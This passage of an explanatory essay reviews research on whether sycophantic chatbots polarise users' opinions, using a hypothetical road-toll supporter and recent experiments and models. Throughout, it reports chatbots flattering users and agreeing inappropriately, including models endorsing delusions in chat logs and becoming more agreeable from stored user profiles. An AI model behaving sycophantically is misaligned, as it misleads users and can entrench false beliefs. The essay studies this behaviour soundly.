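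The measure may have left little room for opinions to become more extreme. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own statement, which they had just checked, so many probably started near the top of the scale. That could hide a shift toward more extreme opinions but not toward more moderate ones, and the disagreeing chatbots didn't make opinions more moderate either.

Participants' feelings toward the parties did change. The gap in warmth between the two parties fell by 5.3 points more when the agreeing chatbot posed as an opponent than when it posed as a fellow partisan. Agreement can therefore reduce affective polarisation if it comes from an unexpected source. An ordinary chatbot doesn't present itself as a member of either party, so Joan is unlikely to get this benefit.

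### Choices that moved toward the middle

Conlon and Schwardmann tested a much wider range of questions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten of thirty possible decisions, most of them with real money at stake. In one, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. In others, they chose investments, estimated a tax bill or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

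Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For another third, they talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes before choosing, and for the rest they talked to a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot had one extra line of instructions, which was to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

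Both chatbots favoured the participants' leanings. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments on the user's side | | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between the two sides, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change compared with no chat | | -0.22 | -0.03 |

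The ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together, and each side moved about equally far. The more sycophantic one had no reliable effect in either direction, so the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the moderation but didn't leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

The figure of 0.22 is probably a little too high. Three of the thirty decisions had only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to switch sides. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's confidence in each option, the effect fell to 0.13. That is still the opposite of what most experts expected. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two sides apart. Only six predicted that it would bring them together and that its sycophancy would weaken this effect.

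The estimates pointed toward moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even borderline evidence of polarisation.

People became more certain of their choices even as those choices moved toward the middle. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had made the right choice, and the more sycophantic version raised certainty further. But they did not become more certain that the right answer was on the side they had first leaned toward. If Joan reacted like them, she might move from +0.30 to +0.25 and feel more confident about +0.25 than she had about +0.30.

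Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's information had more effect than its flattery. Someone who leans toward sending the stranger a lot of money has probably already thought of reasons to do so. Reasons against it are more likely to be new, so they may have more influence even if the chatbot mentions fewer of them. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which suggests they learned something.

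The data count against the main alternative explanations. If people were reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated choices more, but it moderated them less. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result either, because tasks that took longer didn't show more moderation. Random mistakes could pull choices toward the middle, but they wouldn't make answers more accurate.

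### Whether people want more agreement

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones. This doesn't show that people want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives them. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people about their chatbot after every conversation. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to request the same chatbot for a later task, which 65% did on average. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that 1% of them, chosen at random, would have one of their requests count.

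These differences are tiny, and the last one is only borderline significant, but they give companies little reason to make chatbots even more sycophantic, at least for this kind of decision. People were also no more likely to ask for AI advice on the tasks where it was more polarising.

The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about two thirds of the 54 other models to which the researchers sent the same opening messages. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase could be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, it would take about ten years to reach the level of the stronger version, which didn't polarise choices.

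But this comparison used first replies, which the models wrote without any information about the user. Researchers at Penn State found that information from earlier conversations made four out of five models more agreeable, and that a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. A chatbot that has talked with Joan for months may give her more one-sided replies than any in this comparison.

### Certainty without learning

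Batista and Griffiths tested whether a chatbot can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and got another sequence from a chatbot.

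Many people guess that the numbers have to go up by two. A chatbot could support this guess with 8-10-12 or contradict it with 2-8-14, and both sequences fit the real rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |
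| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, had much the same effect as the one meant to confirm people's guesses. Another version had instructions to praise participants' thinking, but no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise alone made things worse.

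The experiment had no group that worked without AI. People are bad at this puzzle on their own because they tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so the ordinary chatbot may only have failed to help, without doing any harm. The comparison with random sequences may also be slightly off, because 16% of the group that saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

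This may be why Batista and Griffiths's results look so different from those of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared it with one that supplied unusually useful evidence. An ordinary chatbot can be more helpful than no chatbot but much less helpful than a random sample of the facts.

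Many users also say that AI makes them more certain. *Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make people doubt their beliefs. However, these are self-reports, and someone who has fewer doubts hasn't necessarily changed position.

### How a rational user could spiral into a false belief

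A small increase in certainty could become a large one if it affects what the chatbot says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their user has to decide which of two answers is true. Suppose that the toll really will reduce traffic and that Joan starts out thinking the chances are 50:50. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

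1. Joan says whether she thinks the toll will work. She picks her answer at random in line with her belief, so if she is 70% sure that it will, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports evidence for whatever Joan just said, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
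4. Joan updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the side it supports. To become 99% sure of the false view that the toll won't work, she needs twelve more reports supporting it than opposing it. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of confidence in a false view a catastrophic delusional spiral.

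If p is the probability that Joan gives to the truth, her next report supports the truth with probability

0.6(1-π) + πp

At π = 0.8 and p = 0.5, this is 52%, so the evidence slightly favors the truth. But a single misleading report lowers Joan's p to 0.4, and the next report is then only 44% likely to support the truth. Her changed belief makes further misleading reports more likely, much as an early click on the wrong headline can lead a news feed to show more like it.

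A spiral is less likely with a less sycophantic chatbot. If π is below 1/6, most reports support the truth even if Joan is convinced of the opposite, so a spiral requires a long and unlikely run of misleading reports. If the chatbot can select evidence but not invent it, the limit rises to 5/12, because sometimes both pieces of evidence point to the truth and the chatbot has nothing else to report.

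Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. Hardly any users spiralled with an impartial chatbot. The share who spiralled was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of users became 99% sure of the false answer. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users.

Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did better, but they were still at risk from moderate sycophancy. When π was 0.6 or more, they increasingly noticed that the chatbot agreed with everything, and discounted what it told them. They had more trouble detecting sycophancy when the chatbot selected true evidence than when it invented evidence.

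Several assumptions make the spiral this strong. Joan treats every report as new evidence of the same strength, even after 100 rounds, although a real chatbot would soon repeat itself. She has no other source of information, such as a friend in a city that already has a toll. She also states her opinion every time. If she asked neutral questions instead, the chatbot would have nothing to agree with and the loop would end. Finally, she starts with no view. In the simulations, a starting belief that leaned toward the truth led to fewer spirals.

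The value of π also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. But about 62% of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot supported the user, and in Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot with π = 0.24 would support an undecided user that often. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that ordinary chatbots may be much closer than that estimate implies to the level where false beliefs stop sustaining themselves.

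The model also describes only how certain someone is about a factual question. Joan could become 99% sure that the toll will reduce traffic and still support it only mildly, because she worries about what it will cost night-shift workers.

Some evidence from real conversations suggests that chatbots and users influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the chat logs of people who developed delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. These conversations had already gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often this happens, and the findings may not apply to milder opinions, such as one about a toll. A better fit is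 also weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested whether a chatbot that disagrees with people can make their opinions less extreme. In two experiments with 1,035 American adults, a version of GPT-4o-mini argued against one of each participant's most polarised views, on topics such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version of the chatbot was firm and direct. A second acknowledged the participant's view and hedged its own claims, and a third did the same but also asked questions and paraphrased what the participant had said. A control group had a pleasant chat about a non-political topic.

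People who got counterarguments ended up with less extreme opinions than the control group. Compared with the firm version, the friendlier version mainly made people feel warmer toward their opponents, more willing to talk to them and readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge.

The comparison with a non-political chat makes this good evidence that the arguments moved people toward the centre. But these were people's most polarised views, which had plenty of room to become milder and little room to become more extreme. Joan's view, at +0.30, could easily move either way.

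Changing people's opinions may not require a conversation. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) describes two trials with representative American samples, on the war in Ukraine and on immigration. In the second, a chatbot reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, but so did paid human persuaders and a fixed text. This fits the finding of Rathje and colleagues that facts, rather than validation, change opinions.

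### Why the experiments disagree

The most useful difference is probably how one-sided the chatbot's arguments were compared with the person's own opinion. Suppose each argument for the toll counts as +1 and each argument against it as -1. If 62% of the arguments the chatbot gives Joan are favourable, they average +0.24, slightly milder than her own opinion. With the weights from the feed examples, she would end up at +0.27. If 77% were favourable, the average would be about +0.55, and she would end up at +0.42.

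Someone who starts at +0.60 would become milder with either chatbot. A chatbot can therefore agree with people most of the time and still be more balanced than they are. This rough calculation suggests that agreement is most likely to make mild supporters more extreme, since strong supporters already hold a more one-sided view than most chatbots present.

The calculation fits the main results fairly well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people's choices more moderate, while the more sycophantic one left them roughly where they were, as mirroring would. Rathje and colleagues' agreeing chatbot, which presented the facts from one side, made people's opinions more extreme. However, the calculation treats all arguments as equally strong, and one good objection to the toll could outweigh several weak points in its favour.

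The effect may also depend on the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Few people's identity is tied to how much to invest in a hypothetical company, so they may accept a new consideration more readily than they would on abortion. On the four political topics in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, ordinary chatbots didn't polarise people or clearly moderate them.

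Information can change people's beliefs despite their political identity. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception they held about economic policy with ChatGPT. The conversations corrected many of these misconceptions, and the effect was only 28% smaller when participants first read that the chatbot was biased against their party. But these were factual mistakes, which are easier to correct than opinions about whether a policy is fair.

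Information can also make an opinion more extreme. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots draw people toward mainstream and expert views. If most transport experts strongly supported the toll, a chatbot that accurately reported this could move Joan from +0.30 to +0.60 without flattering her. To attribute such a shift to sycophancy, researchers would need to compare an agreeable chatbot with an equally informative one that doesn't know her opinion.

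### Beyond a single conversation

Nearly all of these effects come from a single short conversation, or from a few minutes on each of several tasks. A loop requires the effects to last and accumulate. Suppose each weekly conversation moved Joan outward by 0.05, about as much as in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues. If none of the shift faded, she would go from +0.30 to +1 in 14 weeks. If half of her accumulated shift faded before each new conversation, she would never pass +0.40.

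Evidence on whether these shifts last is mixed. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks, and nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. By contrast, a 20-point reduction in polarisation lasted a month in the first experiment of *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. Both results concern shifts that reduced polarisation, and a shift toward more extreme opinions might fade faster or more slowly.

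Ibrahim and colleagues had a representative sample of Americans use a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Using it changed how people approached their closest relationships, but the study was not about political opinions. No similar trial seems to have tracked opinions on public issues over several months.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly became more moderate after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who used it less often. This is weak evidence against the idea that months of flattery make people easier to polarise. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as in how well they have learned to discount a chatbot's compliments.

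## How conversation differs from a feed, and how a changed opinion returns to the chatbot

Suppose a year of agreeable conversations has moved Joan's opinion from +0.30 to +0.60. Under Premise 4, her new opinion leads the chatbot further in the same direction. A news recommender would pick up the change from her clicks, but a chatbot keeps no record of clicks. Her new opinion can reach the chatbot through what she writes in the current conversation, through stored notes about her, or through the training of a later version.

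| Route | What changes | How fast | Does it need a rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | The record of Joan's clicks | By the next article | No, only clicks |
| Current conversation | The text that the model reads before it answers | By the next message | No |
| Stored memory | Notes that the system adds to her later conversations | By a later conversation | No |
| Retraining | The adjustable values of the model that everyone uses | Weeks or months | Often, though companies can also train on the conversations themselves |

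Joan's thumbs-up matters only for retraining. Her opinion would still reach the chatbot through the conversation and the memory even if the company ignored ratings. But earlier training on ratings may have made the model more likely to agree with the text it is given.

### Within a single conversation

A language model answers by continuing all the text it has been given, including Joan's earlier messages and its own earlier answers. Its adjustable values don't change during the conversation. If a few agreeable answers lead Joan to write more strongly about the toll, the model is then continuing a more strongly worded conversation, and it may answer in similarly strong terms.

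Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this "bidirectional belief amplification". In their account, the chatbot tends to agree and to adapt to whatever role the conversation suggests, while the person is prone to confirmation bias and favors comforting conclusions. Each answer strengthens the person's belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next answer. They focus mainly on mental illness (a folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce), but expect subtler versions of this effect in the general population.

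To test the idea, they had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations. The simulated user began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch, and asked whether this was deliberate. Users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. After ten turns, another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The user's rating predicted the chatbot's rating in the next message (coefficient 0.45), and the chatbot's rating predicted the user's (0.37).

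The user and the chatbot influence each other in these results, but their paranoia won't necessarily keep growing. If the numbers are points on the ten-point scale, one extra point of paranoia in the user adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's answer, and that increase adds 0.17 points to the user's next message. The effect then grows or dies out depending on how much of its own earlier paranoia each side carries over. With these coefficients, it dies out if both carry over less than about 59%.

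The experiment's bigger limitation is that it involved no people. It shows that a language model adapts to paranoid text, including text from another language model told to be paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that nobody knows how common such amplification is among real users.

A user can affect a chatbot's answer to a political question without stating an opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the words alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% for three commercial ones. Questions with a political assumption built in had a larger average effect than loaded words, at 1.14 points on a five-point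 scale compared with 0.74. Some of that effect may only mean that the models accepted the assumption, not that they changed their position on the policy.

This is probably the most direct way for premise 4 to be true of a chatbot. Joan may start by asking about "the toll" and, as her support grows, begin to call it "the clean-air charge". Her questions would then get more favourable answers. The effect can outlast the conversation, even if the chatbot has no memory, because Joan brings her new opinion and vocabulary to the next one.

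### Does the chatbot follow the user or run ahead?

A chatbot that only mirrored Joan's opinion would keep her where she is, so to make her more extreme, it generally has to express a more extreme opinion than hers. This is hard to test because researchers have to place the user and the chatbot on the same scale.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people and a chatbot changed each other's positions, using 266 Americans and 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. About two thirds of the participants spent at least ten minutes debating a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue against their view. The rest read a fixed statement of the opposing case. On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their position by an average of 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 for those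 who only read, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The chatbot changed its own position by 1.19 points. The gap between the participants' positions and the chatbot's fell by about half, from 3.46 points to 1.71.

Another version of the chatbot, which knew the participant's background and general opinions, moved 1.48 points, though the extra movement could be due to chance. Participants noticed that the chatbot had come closer to them but underestimated by how much.

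The chatbot moved toward its users' positions, but on average it stopped near neutral, well short of where the users stood. The researchers had set it to start on the opposite side, so the experiment did not test what happens when a chatbot agrees with Joan from the beginning.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, come closer to measuring overshoot. They ran nearly 150,000 five-turn conversations between simulated users and four models from the Qwen and Llama families. They also rebuilt several thousand real debates from Debate.org, replacing one debater with a model. Other language models then judged whether each answer challenged the user's argument, qualified it, accepted it or amplified it.

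When the simulated users argued freely from their assigned politics, 39.2% of final answers accepted the user's argument and 15.3% amplified it. With real arguments from Debate.org, 20.7% accepted the argument, 0.7% amplified it, and most challenged the user. The simulated users had instructions to keep pressing their point, which may explain the difference.

Amplifying an argument isn't quite the same as overshoot, since a model can endorse an argument warmly without taking a more extreme position. But suppose that amplifying answers do overshoot, accepting answers match the user's position, and all other answers are neutral. For the average answer to the simulated users to be as extreme as the user, the amplifying answers would have to be about four times as extreme as the user. For Joan, at +0.30, that would be +1.2, which is off the scale. By this rough measure, the models' average answer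 fell short even of mirroring the user.

Agreement did grow as the conversation went on. For left-wing simulated users, the share of answers that accepted or amplified their argument rose from 48.2% in the first turn to 81.9% in the fifth. The final shares for the five political groups were:

| Simulated user | Answers that accepted or amplified the argument |
|---|---|
| Radical left | 70.9% |
| Left | 81.9% |
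| Centre | 63.8% |
| Right | 37.4% |
| Radical right | 18.6% |

Radical users on both the left and the right met more resistance than milder ones. If the same held for one person over time, someone who moved from the left to the radical left would get less agreement than before, contrary to premise 4. But the table compares different users and doesn't follow anyone as their opinion changes.

The models also treated the left much more favourably than the right. The difference remained when left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position, and when two opposing users took part in one conversation. Further training can change this gap. When the researchers trained two of the models on political articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, the gap almost vanished in one and slightly reversed in the other. If these models associate road tolls with the left, Joan would get more agreement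 than Peter. That could lead both of them toward supporting the toll instead of moving their opinions further apart.

Some evidence of following also comes from real online discussions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that replies people wrote with AI help shifted further toward the slant of the post they were answering than replies people wrote alone. A direct test of overshoot would start with people who hold mild opinions, have them talk to an ordinary chatbot for several weeks, and score the opinions of both the person and the chatbot after every message.

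### What a chatbot remembers about its user

Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. The notes come from what the user has written, so they can record that Joan supports the toll even if she never gives a reply a thumbs-up.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it should correct or qualify what the user says. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed author directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

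A profile of a different person made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered. A long stretch of unrelated science and maths questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from someone other than the person who wrote the message. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, which suggests that a note about Joan matters most at the start of a conversation.

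The people in these profiles were invented, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Penn State finding in the previous section, used real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students each sent about 90 messages to a study chatbot, asking their everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. The table shows how often the models found no fault with that person, and how many percentage points the student's chat history or a memory profile added to that rate.

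| Model | Without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Part of the profile's effect may come from the accompanying instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues also found that long conversations with nothing personal in them made some models more agreeable, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not find. But the results for GPT 5.1 suggest that a model can use a memory without becoming more agreeable, at least in this kind of test.

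The students also rated how closely explanations of policies on subjects such as taxes and immigration matched their own views. The result was different for these political answers, as adding a student's chat history had no reliable effect overall. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from the history, and most of what people ask a chatbot reveals little about their politics. When the model's guess was very accurate, the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

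If the notes state a user's politics, the model doesn't have to guess them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short biographies of their users and found that answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on the five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Those gaps are about 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale from -1 to +1. Joan and Peter's mild starting opinions are 0.6 apart, so some models may already give opposing users answers that differ by about as much.

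Premise 4 also requires the notes to record how strong an opinion is. "Supports the toll" fits Joan at both +0.30 and +0.60, so with that note her change of opinion would make no difference to the chatbot. If the note said "mildly supports the toll" and the system never updated it, it would even keep the answers near her old position. The answers could move outward with her only if the system updated the notes as her opinion grew stronger.

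### Retraining on everyone

A later version of the chatbot may learn from Joan's ratings or conversations, along with those of millions of other people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can cause "lock-in", in which one belief becomes dominant across a whole population and stays that way while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, a chatbot and its users estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much the toll will reduce traffic. In every round, each of them gets a new and slightly inaccurate measurement. The users tell the chatbot what they believe and how sure they are, and the chatbot combines their beliefs and announces the result. The users then treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the chatbot. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report more confidence than they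 should. The chatbot passes this extra confidence on to everyone, and they count it again.

Let N be the number of users plus the chatbot, λ₁ the weight that the chatbot gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the chatbot's. (These have nothing to do with the λ that measures the strength of training.) A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Going from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

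(N-1)·λ₁·λ₂

If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the new measurements soon have almost no effect and errors in the early ones are never corrected. In simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. But if the chatbot gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ is 1/(N-1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Their theorem also shows only that the final belief won't be exactly right, not how wrong it will be.

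The researchers then simulated the process using written opinions. A hundred copies of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions on a contested claim, such as that population decline will benefit future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the hundred then revised their views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. This corresponds to -0.8 or +0.8 on the scale used for Joan.

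If Joan and Peter both ended at +0.8, they would be more extreme but no longer polarised, whereas people usually fear that chatbots will drive two camps apart. It isn't clear what made the simulated group extreme, because people in the mathematical model only average their beliefs. The summaries may have favoured the more popular view, or turned a slight majority into a confident statement. The authority also read the opinions directly, so the simulation involved neither ratings nor retraining.

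To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged related ones in a tree. Focusing on concepts about morality, politics and religion, they measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were in the tree. The trend in diversity turned downward each of the three times the website switched to a newer GPT version.

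Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that newer versions had learned from more recent human data and reinforced the ideas in it. Other explanations are possible. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract people who want those done, users with unusual requests may move to another model, or the website's audience may change for unrelated reasons. Qiu and colleagues reply that such influences usually change gradually. The website also tended to switch to new versions after OpenAI's release dates, which makes launch publicity a less likely cause.

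When the researchers compared each of the most active 1% of users with themselves before and after a switch, all six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were significant. Over the whole period, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops happened.

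The measure also tracks what people write about, not which side they take. If a thousand people who had been writing about different subjects all began arguing about road tolls, measured diversity would collapse, even if half supported tolls and half opposed them. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence that opinions converged and no evidence that they became more extreme.

### Feed and conversation side by side

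The table compares the feed in Rossi and colleagues' model with a conversation, and gives the likely effect of each difference on the loop.

| Feed | Conversation | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Picks existing articles | Writes an answer for Joan | Stronger |
| Every article fully for or fully against | Any position, or both sides in one answer | Weaker |
| A separate record for each reader | One model that has to infer her side | Weaker, unless it infers well |
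| Many authors | One voice | Probably stronger |
| Arrives unasked | Answers her own question | Stronger on her topics, absent on others |
| Headlines | Reasons and facts | Stronger, but in either direction |

A feed can run out of good articles in favour of a local toll, but a chatbot can always write another argument and can build it around Joan's street. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, participants who changed their minds found half of the chatbot's messages with personal stories persuasive, compared with 34% of those with logical arguments. After nine arguments for the toll, though, a tenth is unlikely to tell Joan much that is new.

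The chatbot's freedom to take any position matters more, because it removes the pull toward the extremes that comes from articles all being at +1 or -1. A chatbot can write an answer at +0.30, or mention two objections after three arguments in favour. It can show her the other side in every answer, whereas a feed has to set aside some of its articles to do so.

Because a chatbot is a single source, Joan is less likely than on a feed to come across a dissenting author by accident. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as selective facts or an assumption built into an answer, can add up to considerable influence. She may also mistake ten agreeable answers for ten independent opinions, much as users do in Qiu and colleagues' model. But a chatbot that raises objections may give her a more balanced view than fifty authors who all agree with her.

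A conversation also depends on what Joan asks. Her feed may show her articles about the toll every morning, while she may go months without mentioning it to the chatbot. When she does, her wording slants the answer. But she can also ask for the best case against the toll, which most feeds don't let her do.

Finally, reasons and facts probably change opinions more than headlines do, so each exchange with a chatbot can have a larger effect, toward either the extremes or the middle. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the reasons and facts an ordinary chatbot gave moved people toward the middle.

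### One model for supporters and opponents

The hardest case for the loop is a single model whose users are evenly divided. Suppose half are at +0.30, like Joan, and half at -0.30, like Peter. A quarter of the model's answers argue for the toll at +0.30, a quarter argue against it at -0.30, and half are balanced. Every user scores an answer on their own side 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and an answer on the other side 0.

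If the model can't tell supporters from opponents, training on these scores changes nothing. Answers for the toll get 1 from Joan and 0 from Peter, an average of 0.5. Answers against it and balanced answers also average 0.5. If people score balanced answers slightly higher, at 0.7, training at a strength of λ = 4 (as in the earlier examples) raises the balanced share from 50% to 69%. In this case, a preference for agreement makes the chatbot more even-handed.

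If the model can infer which side each user is on, the scores no longer cancel out. With a score of 0.5 for balanced answers, the same training raises the share of Joan's answers that favour the toll to 78%. The average position of her answers becomes +0.23, and Peter's becomes -0.23. Someone who tested the model with a neutral question might notice no change. The inference has to be fairly reliable to produce shifts this large. If it is right only three times out of four, Joan's average is about +0.07.

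Suppose Joan moves out to +0.60 and Peter to -0.60, for whatever reason, and the company trains the next version the same way from the same starting model.

| What the model can infer | Average answers to Joan and Peter at first | After they move outward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Their side | +0.23 and -0.23 | +0.23 and -0.23 |
| Their side and how strongly they feel | +0.23 and -0.23 | +0.46 and -0.46 |

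Premise 4 holds only in the last row, where the answers argue for the user's own position and so become more extreme as it does. Even there, the answers are milder than the user's opinion, so under Joan's update rule they don't push her any further. They would do so only if users preferred answers more extreme than their own opinions. In that case, sharing one model would no longer protect users, because Joan and Peter would both reward answers that go a step further than the user. The model could learn to do this from their pooled ratings and apply it to new people and topics.

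The loop is different when users are unevenly split. If 70% of users support the toll and the model can't tell who they are, answers in favour earn an average of 0.7 and answers against earn 0.3. Training moves the average answer to +0.11 for everyone, including Peter. If this persuades some opponents and support rises to 80%, the next version's answers average +0.16. Each version then helps enlarge the majority that trains the next, and Peter's side gradually disappears.
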